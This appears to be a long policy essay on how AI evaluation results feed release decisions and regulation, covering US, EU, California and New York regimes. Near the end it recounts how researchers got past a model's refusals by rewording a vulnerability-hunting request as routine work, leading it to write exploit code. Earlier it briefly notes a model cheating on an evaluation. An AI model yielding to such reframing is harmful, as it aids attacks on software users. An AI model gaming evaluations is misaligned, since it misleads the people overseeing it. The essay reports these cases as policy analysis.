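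The method of combining scores can decide such a case. Suppose a person takes five tests, with an average score of 75 and a lowest score of 72. The lowest score alone gives a range of 67 to 77, which includes 70. If the errors are independent, averaging all five scores reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points and narrows the range to roughly 73 to 77, which excludes 70. But the errors may not be independent, because people can improve with practice and several tests may share the same fault.

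On 21 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) without deciding it, explaining in an unsigned order only that it should not have agreed to hear the case. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that the Court has still not settled whether and how states may consider multiple IQ scores. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the case did not equip the Court to give meaningful guidance, and noted that even experts disagree about the right method. Four justices dissented, and Justice Alito complained that the dismissal added to the confusion, as KPLC's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama death penalty case* (2026) reports. The lower court had considered evidence about Smith's life as well as his scores, and its decision stands, so Alabama can't execute him.

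The result of an AI evaluation can depend on how evaluators score and combine the evidence. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on which of three methods it used to score the model's cheating. If the people who set a threshold don't say how to combine the evidence, whoever writes the summary will make that choice.

### Value choices inside a performance test

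Designing a test involves value judgments, so evaluators cannot leave all of them to the decision-maker. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four "techno-normative" choices, which are technical decisions that also settle whose errors and harms count. Its case study is the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying the level.

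Suppose an app claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 200 people in a population of 100,000 have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy would also be right 99.8% of the time, but it would miss all 200 cancers. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, which few patients would accept. A developer can give missed cancers more weight, but then has to decide how many needless examinations are as bad as one missed cancer.

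A test of hacking ability involves the same four choices:

| Choice | Melanoma detection | Hacking ability, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Which metric to use | whether a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm | whether a partly completed attack counts |
| How to balance several metrics | how many needless referrals to accept in order to find more cancers | whether failure at one kind of attack can offset success at another |
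| How to measure | which ethnic groups, ages and cameras the test images represent | which networks, defences and tools the test includes |
| Where to set the threshold | whether to match an average dermatologist, the best one or neither | what success rate requires a restriction |

The right threshold depends on how people will use the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a program replacing dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while a less accurate one might be good enough to supplement visits to a family doctor.

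They recommend reporting metrics separately and documenting the value judgments as well as the statistical weights. This is sensible because a combined score can hide a serious weakness. But following this advice doesn't settle which judgments a regulator should accept, and they don't claim that it does.

Even if values affect every test, a finding can still be distinguished from a verdict, though less sharply. Choosing to test models on AISI's Zero Energy network instead of a hospital's was a value judgment. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and people who disagree about the choice of network can still agree on that count. They can also agree on what the count leaves out if the evaluator explains how the test works.

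Evaluators also can't determine from the data whether a release distributes harm fairly, even if they can estimate who would suffer. Suppose two releases would each add 4 successful attacks a year, one mostly against banks and the other mostly against small hospitals. The totals are the same, but the banks can absorb a loss more easily, and some may be paying customers who benefit from the model. The hospitals' patients gain little from the release and have not agreed to the risk.

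Differences in values don't always change the decision. If a model reliably helped novices make a pandemic virus, almost any reasonable weighing of harms and benefits would rule out open release. A decision-maker should not reopen such a case just because release decisions depend on values in general. Disagreement about values matters most when a result is near a threshold, or when the people who gain from a release are not the people it could harm.

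### Who may decide, and who may object

Under Rule 704(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness in a criminal case must not give an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that is part of the crime or of a defence. Congress added the rule in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. A psychiatrist can still describe a defendant's illness and its usual effects, but the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides whether the defendant was legally insane.

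The rule is narrow. In most other cases, an expert may give an opinion on the question the court has to decide, and the jury is free to reject it. An expert can also easily come close to breaking the rule without doing so. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), a driver caught at the border with methamphetamine said she did not know it was in the car. An investigator testified that most drug couriers know they are carrying drugs. The Supreme Court allowed this testimony by six votes to three, because he had not given an opinion about Diaz herself. The dissenters thought he had in effect told the jury what to conclude.

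An AI evaluator can influence a release decision without making an explicit recommendation. Most executives who read "Most models with this score have caused serious incidents" would take it as advice against releasing the next one. The statement may be true and useful, but the decision-maker still has to ask how similar the earlier models were to the new one, and the evaluator should provide enough information to answer.

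A more ambitious account of what a verdict needs comes from Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. Their target is the idea that understanding a model's internal workings should decide whether people may use it. They cite a clinical study in which a model's internal activity revealed hazards far more often than its answers did, a gap of 53 percentage points. So even good knowledge of what happens inside a model doesn't ensure safe behaviour. They argue that permission to use an AI system should have six properties:

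- it covers a specific use;
- independent people can check the evidence;
- someone monitors the system after release;
- a named person or organisation is responsible;
- people affected can obtain reasons and appeal;
- someone can withdraw the permission, under conditions set in advance.

In a high-stakes use, a system that lacks one of the six properties can't make up for it by being strong in another. A system that passes on all six can be considered for deployment but doesn't have to be deployed, because an institution still has to judge the remaining risk.

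Konrad and colleagues point out that society already trusts experts whose thinking it can't inspect. A hospital can let a surgeon operate without a theory of her mind because it relies on examinations, supervised practice and monitoring of her results, and can stop her if she proves incompetent. Existing oversight of AI often lacks some of these protections. Konrad and colleagues cite a review which found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (9%) had documents containing a forward-looking study of performance after release.

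The proposal is better suited to an AI system that helps a bank assess loans than to the release of a frontier model, because the bank is a known organisation and a rejected applicant can appeal. For an open model, the proposal would hold anyone who builds it into a service responsible for that use. This doesn't cover someone who downloads the model to write malware without asking permission. The decision to publish the weights therefore needs its own verdict, with the developer responsible for it.

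It's also hard to say who should be able to contest a release decision. A company denied permission has money, lawyers and a clear interest in appealing, but the future victims of an attack don't yet know they will be harmed. If only the company can object, appeals will tend to loosen restrictions, so outside researchers or a public body should also be able to challenge a release.

A right to contest a decision is of little use without evidence and the staff to examine the decision. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school with its own experts in AI governance that nearly signed a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying. The school removed the clause in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues think lawmakers should make such terms unenforceable in government contracts for systems that affect people's rights or safety.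 They also want evaluators to be independent and properly funded. The US Treasury, with more than 100,000 staff, has fewer than five people working full-time on evaluation.

A private company doesn't need a public hearing every time it launches a product, and its executives may hold back their own model for any lawful reason. But they don't have the authority to decide whether a release complies with the law, or whether the public should accept the risk. A government may have to restrict a dangerous model before hearing objections. In that case, it can make the restriction expire soon and hear the company in the meantime.

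### The case for fixed cut-offs

Meeting all these requirements takes time. Smith's crime was in 1997, and the dispute over his IQ scores was still before the Supreme Court in 2026. But developers replace their leading models within months. A company that has published a limit can apply it the day results arrive, its customers can plan for the outcome, and outsiders can see whether it makes an exception.

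In his dissent in *Hall*, Justice Alito warned that tying the law to the changing views of professional associations would lead to instability and prolonged litigation. His warning applies here to some extent, because AI evaluation changes much faster than psychiatry. If each new testing method reopens a decision, a well-funded developer may be able to keep a weak restriction under dispute until the model is obsolete.

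Discretion can also give a decision-maker more room than a clear rule would to ignore good evidence. After *Atkins*, Texas courts considered a list of factors that included whether people who knew a defendant as a child had thought him disabled. The state's highest criminal court relied on those factors when it rejected Bobby James Moore's claim that he was disabled, despite his IQ score of 74 and substantial clinical evidence. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2017, partly because the factors reflected popular stereotypes more than medical knowledge.

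Discretion can also be an excuse for doing nothing. US federal agencies can decide which programmes are significant enough to evaluate. Ho and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 uses of AI in 2024 that affected people's rights, including facial recognition and traveller screening, but didn't mention any of them in its evaluation plan for 2025.

A fixed target is hard to manipulate only if the people held to it can't choose it. Ho and colleagues describe agencies that learned to set goals they could reliably meet. In 2023, the Social Security Administration aimed to process new disability claims in an average of 164 days but took 218. It then set its 2025 target at 215 days. Homeland Security reported that a system for identifying suspicious travellers and cargo was beating all its targets, but none of them covered its accuracy or how often it flagged innocent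 people.

A fixed cut-off works best in a narrow set of cases, where the measure closely matches the harm, someone independent sets the limit, and the rule allows for measurement error. A limit on how often known jailbreaks get past a model's filters could meet these conditions.

### Presumptions that a company can rebut

Under a rebuttable presumption, a test result settles the matter for now, and anyone who disagrees has to show why it shouldn't. This keeps some of the speed of a fixed rule while leaving room for evidence that the drafters didn't foresee.

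European product law already works partly this way. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that a company following an officially adopted technical standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Using the standard is voluntary, and a company can prove compliance by other means. The researchers expect the forthcoming standard on accuracy to guide procedures more than it settles value judgments, leaving many of those judgments to companies and enforcement agencies.

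For dangerous capabilities, the guard band could set the score that triggers the presumption. In the earlier hacking example, the limit was a true success rate of 50% and the highest acceptable score was 40%. A score above 40% would create a presumption that the model needs restricted access. The company could rebut it with types of evidence specified in advance, such as a larger test or proof that equally capable models are already freely available. People who don't work on the product would decide whether the rebuttal succeeds. The restriction would stay in force until they decided, so the company would gain nothing from delay.

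A score of 40% or less would create the opposite presumption. An outside researcher could rebut it by showing that better tools raise the score above 40%.

Rebuttals risk becoming routine. If a company rebuts nine presumptions out of ten, its limit does little more than require a written justification. Publishing the number of attempted and successful rebuttals would expose this, although a high success rate might also mean that the limit is too strict. The standard of proof for a rebuttal should depend on what the company wants to do. "More likely than not" may be enough to allow a short trial with vetted users, but it is a low standard for publishing model weights.

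### When a policy preference looks like a test result

The reverse error is to present a policy preference as something a test established. Florida did this in Hall's case. The IQ score of 70 came from clinical practice, but the state chose to make it a strict cut-off, which the clinical definitions behind *Atkins* had expressly ruled out.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, describe a broader version of this error, in which policymakers treat an AI test as if it were a standard. A technical standard, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization, gains its legitimacy from a long process in which experts and affected groups try to agree. Engineers use tests to check whether a product meets that standard. In AI, companies and others often release the test before any such agreement exists. Decisions about whose safety matters and which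 abilities are worth measuring then look like technical details. Companies that design the tests also gain a reputation as experts on the social problems that the tests are said to cover.

Abdu and Jacobs don't think turning every evaluation into a formal standard would solve this, because industry can dominate standards bodies too. They want standards agreed before the tests and a public voice in both. Their essay is an argument about rhetoric and doesn't measure how often officials make this mistake. It also applies less well to a government tester's narrow finding than to a company's claim that its product is "safe".

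As one example, they quote Senate testimony in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. In the quoted passage, he asks for money to improve measurement, although they interpret it as an argument for delaying regulation. Someone who fears overregulation may conclude that, because tests are weak, the government should wait for better ones, while someone who fears a catastrophe may conclude for the same reason that companies should wait before releasing models. Either conclusion also requires a judgment about which mistake would be worse.

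Advocates of restriction can make the reverse error. Suppose an evaluator who opposes open models writes, "Our tests show that publishing these weights would be irresponsible." The tests may have shown that a day's training removed the model's refusals. That is a serious finding, but whether publication is irresponsible also depends on the value of open research and on what attackers can already download. The same applies to a company that says its tests "confirm that the model is ready".

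If someone could accept every measurement and still reject a sentence without contradicting themselves, the sentence contains a policy judgment. Whoever made that judgment should state and defend it separately.

### Model wording for a finding and a verdict

Suppose that the model in the hacking example completes 44 of 100 tasks, and that the company set the 40% acceptance limit before testing. The evaluator could write:

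> We ran version 3.1 of the model once on each of 100 hacking tasks, with its cyber safeguards switched off. It completed 44. We estimate, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on tasks of this kind is between 34% and 54%. Doubling the computing budget did not raise the score, but better tools might. Nobody was defending the target networks, so we expect a lower success rate against defended ones. The score is above the company's acceptance limit of 40%. We did not test the safeguards, estimate how many people would misuse the model, or assess whether its release would be acceptable.

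The comparison with 40% belongs in the finding because anyone can check it. What the company should do about the result belongs in the verdict, which the decision-maker could write as follows:

> Under the company's safety policy, the release committee will offer version 3.1 only to vetted users until 1 March. The policy presumes restricted access when the score is above 40%, and the product team asked us for an exception. We accept that the true success rate is probably below the 50% limit. We refused because small hospitals and firms would bear much of the harm if we were wrong, and they have not agreed to that risk. Some legitimate users will lose several weeks of access, which we consider a smaller harm. One of our five members dissented because similar models are already free. Customers and outside researchers may send evidence against this decision to the board's safety committee by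 15 January. The safety committee may overturn the decision, and none of its members took part in making it.

The dissenting member could have relied on the evaluator's finding unchanged. If the board's committee later sides with that member, it will need to replace the reasons in its verdict, but the evaluator won't need to correct the finding. If a second team finds a tool that raises the score to 58%, the evaluator will have to revise the finding, and the committee must then decide whether vetted access is still enough.

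## What laws and governments attach to evaluation results

The release committee in that example can decide only for its own company, but governments have begun to attach their own consequences to test results. For each set of rules, a developer needs to know which result counts, who interprets it, what consequences follow, and how anyone can challenge it. The US federal government relies mainly on a voluntary arrangement. The European Union can order a model off the market, while California and New York mostly require companies to disclose their risk assessments and keep their published promises.

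### The federal order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order also gave them 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers.

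Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no timetable for releasing the model to the public. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

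The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA probably knows more than any civilian agency about attackers and the flaws they use. But the wording leaves it unclear whether the Director sets the threshold, decides which models have reached it, or does both. If the Director does both, nobody independent of the person who set the threshold checks whether a result reaches it.

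The order also bars officials from treating its provisions on frontier models as authority to require licenses, preclearance or permits. A designation so limited makes a model eligible for early government review but doesn't require the developer to submit it, and the order doesn't specify what should happen if the review finds a serious danger. The designation covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

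### A finished framework that nobody has published

The agencies finished roughly on time. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, from CBS News, reports that a White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended a White House meeting on 4 August. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration has not disclosed the models it covers, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

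Some details have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that models under review would stay in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. Companies the White House didn't invite to the meeting had no way to learn the contents, so a small developer might not know whether its next model is likely to be covered.

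The government seems to have used the process at least once. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or confirm that one took place. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). So outsiders don't know whether the NSA designated Astra a covered model or whether the review affected its release.

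The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could affect testing in Britain, since AISI has examined several American models.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

The government influenced a release before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, had asked it to limit the release, according to Raj (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*.

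Accounts differ on how much control officials had over access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the participation of about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating. It also argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

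OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before the launch, but neither side has said which result, if any, prompted the request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The restriction lasted less than two weeks.

Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, based on anonymous sources, that officials were deciding which organisations could use new frontier models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. One source said future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner. Another said a new clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of approving access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*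 repeats the claim but attributes it to CNBC, so it is not independent confirmation.

A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that testing was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The denial probably describes the order correctly. Just Security, a legal forum, notes that the order cites no statute that would support mandatory licensing, and expects the courts to block any attempt to impose licensing without one. OpenAI could legally have refused the request.

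It is less clear whether refusal was a realistic option. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Critics on the right and the left concluded that the voluntary programme was in practice a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else.

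The timing makes that plausible, but nobody has produced evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. The company also had its own reason to cooperate, since it considered a short preview the best route to a general release. The critics' case would be stronger if a company had refused a request and then suffered for it. Even so, a developer planning a release now has to consider how officials might react to a refusal, and the order gives no guidance on that.

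### How a classified test limits a challenge

There are good reasons to keep a cyber test secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of models' training data, whereas OpenAI couldn't be sure that ExploitBench's answers had stayed out.

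But a developer that wants to contest a result needs information that secrecy withholds. Suppose the threshold is success on half of 100 classified tasks, and a model completes 53. With the test records, the developer might discover that the model completed five of them by exploiting a fault in the scoring software, and argue that the proper score is 48. If officials tell the developer only that its model is covered, it won't know it has this argument. An outsider who suspects that weak elicitation kept a dangerous model below the threshold can't check without the records either.

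The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok expects participating companies to learn their own scores, though employees without security clearance might not. The people who built a model may therefore be unable to see an odd result, even though they could best explain it.

Even a developer with the full records could not formally appeal under the order, which states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A mandatory licence might give developers more protection, because American administrative law generally lets a company sue over an agency's final decision and requires the agency to justify it. A company that agrees to an informal request has no such decision to challenge in court.

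The order also provides for little outside scrutiny. Hickok notes that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for AI decisions to rest on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

The government could reduce these problems without revealing the tasks. It could publish the threshold, the number of runs and the rules for scoring cheating, and let security-cleared reviewers from outside both the NSA and the developer examine disputed results. AISI showed that some openness is possible by describing what its Zero Energy test left out.

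The US Commerce Department's civilian AI testing centre could offer a public check, but it has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who say the administration recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress inconvenient findings, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

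### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page set of voluntary commitments with four layers of controls and audits. The companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for unauthorised access to computer systems, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor and a board committee provide further review.

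CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The published milestones include no test score at which a company must hold back a model. How much the accord constrains companies depends on the standards they adopt and on how much the auditors can see.

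The accord could still gain some legal force. Voluntary commitments can influence what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Someone harmed by a model might cite the accord in a negligence claim against a developer that had no outside audit.

Binding federal duties may come later. A government task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI risks. Its charter includes studying whether to require AI laboratories to notify the government of hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

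### When the EU presumes systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The usual trigger is the amount of computing used in training. Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. A common approximation is

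training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are essentially the model's weights. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. This is easy to calculate before training begins, but it measures the effort put into a model and not what the model can do.

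The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. Low scores on well-designed capability tests could support that argument, but the developer has to make the case, and the Commission can reject it.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing. It considers benchmarks and evaluations along with factors such as the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. After six months, a company with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation.

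The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate any model with systemic risk, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't set a maximum score for any capability.

### The Commission's power to restrict a model

The Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work.

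Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if "necessary and appropriate". Neither phrase corresponds to a particular test result, so the Commission would have to explain why a result justified withdrawing the model instead of, for example, limiting it to vetted users.

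A developer that refuses to comply or give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

These powers come with a right to object that the American arrangement lacks. The Commission must give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before it imposes a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Developers can also ask the EU's courts to annul other binding decisions. A decision normally stays in force during the case, however, so a developer whose product may be obsolete in a year might gain little from eventually winning.

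The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. As of December, the text of the law is still a better guide to these powers than the Commission's use of them. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

### How the Code of Practice handles acceptable risk

A company can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it meets its duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

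The safety chapter comes closest to turning evaluation results into a release rule. For each systemic risk, a signatory has to:

1. define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached;
2. explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable;
3. add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability;
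4. go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable.

If the risks are not acceptable, the company must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

The margin works like a guard band, but it covers weak elicitation and changes after the assessment as well as random error. The Code doesn't specify how wide it should be. The company also chooses the tiers and makes the first judgment about whether the risk is acceptable, so one signatory could release a model while another withholds an equally dangerous one, and both would be following the procedure. The Commission can question those choices, which is an advantage over a safety framework that only its author enforces.

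### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds and how they use their assessments when deciding whether to release a model. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

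SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so an evaluation result can have legal consequences if the company committed in advance to act on it. For example, if a company promises to offer any model that scores above 40% only to vetted users, and then releases one openly, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not name a test, set a passing score or let an official block a release because of a result.

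This makes published promises more credible, but it gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A company that promises to act on "significant" uplift is much harder to sue than one that names a threshold of 10 percentage points. The financial pressure is modest either way, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than California's, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the Act. California's SB 1047, which Governor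 Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban.

Both states considered barring the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, but settled for requiring disclosure. Courts therefore don't have to decide what "unreasonable risk" means for an AI model, but a company that honestly reports an alarming result may still release the model if it has made no promise about such a result. Neither law requires an outside audit. Other states are pursuing their own measures, including Illinois's SB 315, so developers can't assume that California's requirements will remain the most demanding.

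### The regimes compared

| Regime | Which result counts | Who interprets it | What follows | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order of June 2026 | performance on classified cyber tests | the Director of the NSA | an invitation to give the government up to 30 days' early access | no appeal under the order |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | none made public | White House offices | a preview for about 20 companies, lasting under two weeks | refuse, or negotiate |
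| White House accord | no score in the published milestones | the companies, their auditors and board committees | internal controls and reviews | no formal route, though a court might consider the accord in a negligence case |
| EU AI Act | training computation first, then capability evidence and the Commission's own evaluations | the Commission | testing and risk reduction; possibly restriction, withdrawal or fines | rebut the presumption, request reassessment, or go to the EU's courts |
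| EU Code of Practice | the company's measurable risk tiers, with a safety margin | the company first, then the Commission | no release while the company judges the risk unacceptable | the Commission can question the company's judgment |
| California's SB 53 | the company's own assessments and thresholds | the company; a court if the attorney general sues | publication, and penalties for breaking its own framework | defend the case in court |
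| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | much the same as in California | the company, a state office, and a court if the attorney general sues | publication, incident reports and penalties | defend the case in court |

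## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government used export law, rather than any of the rules in that table, to force Anthropic to take two models offline. It acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past one model's safeguards. The controls lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its models back on sale, and much of the government's side comes from anonymous officials.

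### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But Anthropic did not claim that Fable 5 was unbreakable. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic itself had reported that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anyone who had read the launch documents should therefore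 not have been surprised that somebody had found another jailbreak.

According to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security (quoted in Willison, 2026), Amazon's researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but helped once the researchers reworded the request to look like routine work. They then turned the output into test scripts by hand, in several steps. Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

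*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

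There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no detail beyond a "national security threat". The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

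Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It now needed a licence to let any "foreign person", wherever located, use either model, according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. President Trump approved it, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

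### Eighteen days of export controls

Amodei spent the weekend on the phone to officials. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

The government eased restrictions on Mythos 5 first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach people who should not have it, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter let a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Everyone else still needed one, and the restrictions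 on Fable 5 did not change.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

It makes sense that Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, because its users were vetted organisations that already had permission to use the abilities a jailbreak would unlock. The same reasoning makes it harder to explain why the government suspended Mythos 5 at all. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters, but that gave officials no new evidence about whether Anthropic's chosen partners were trustworthy.

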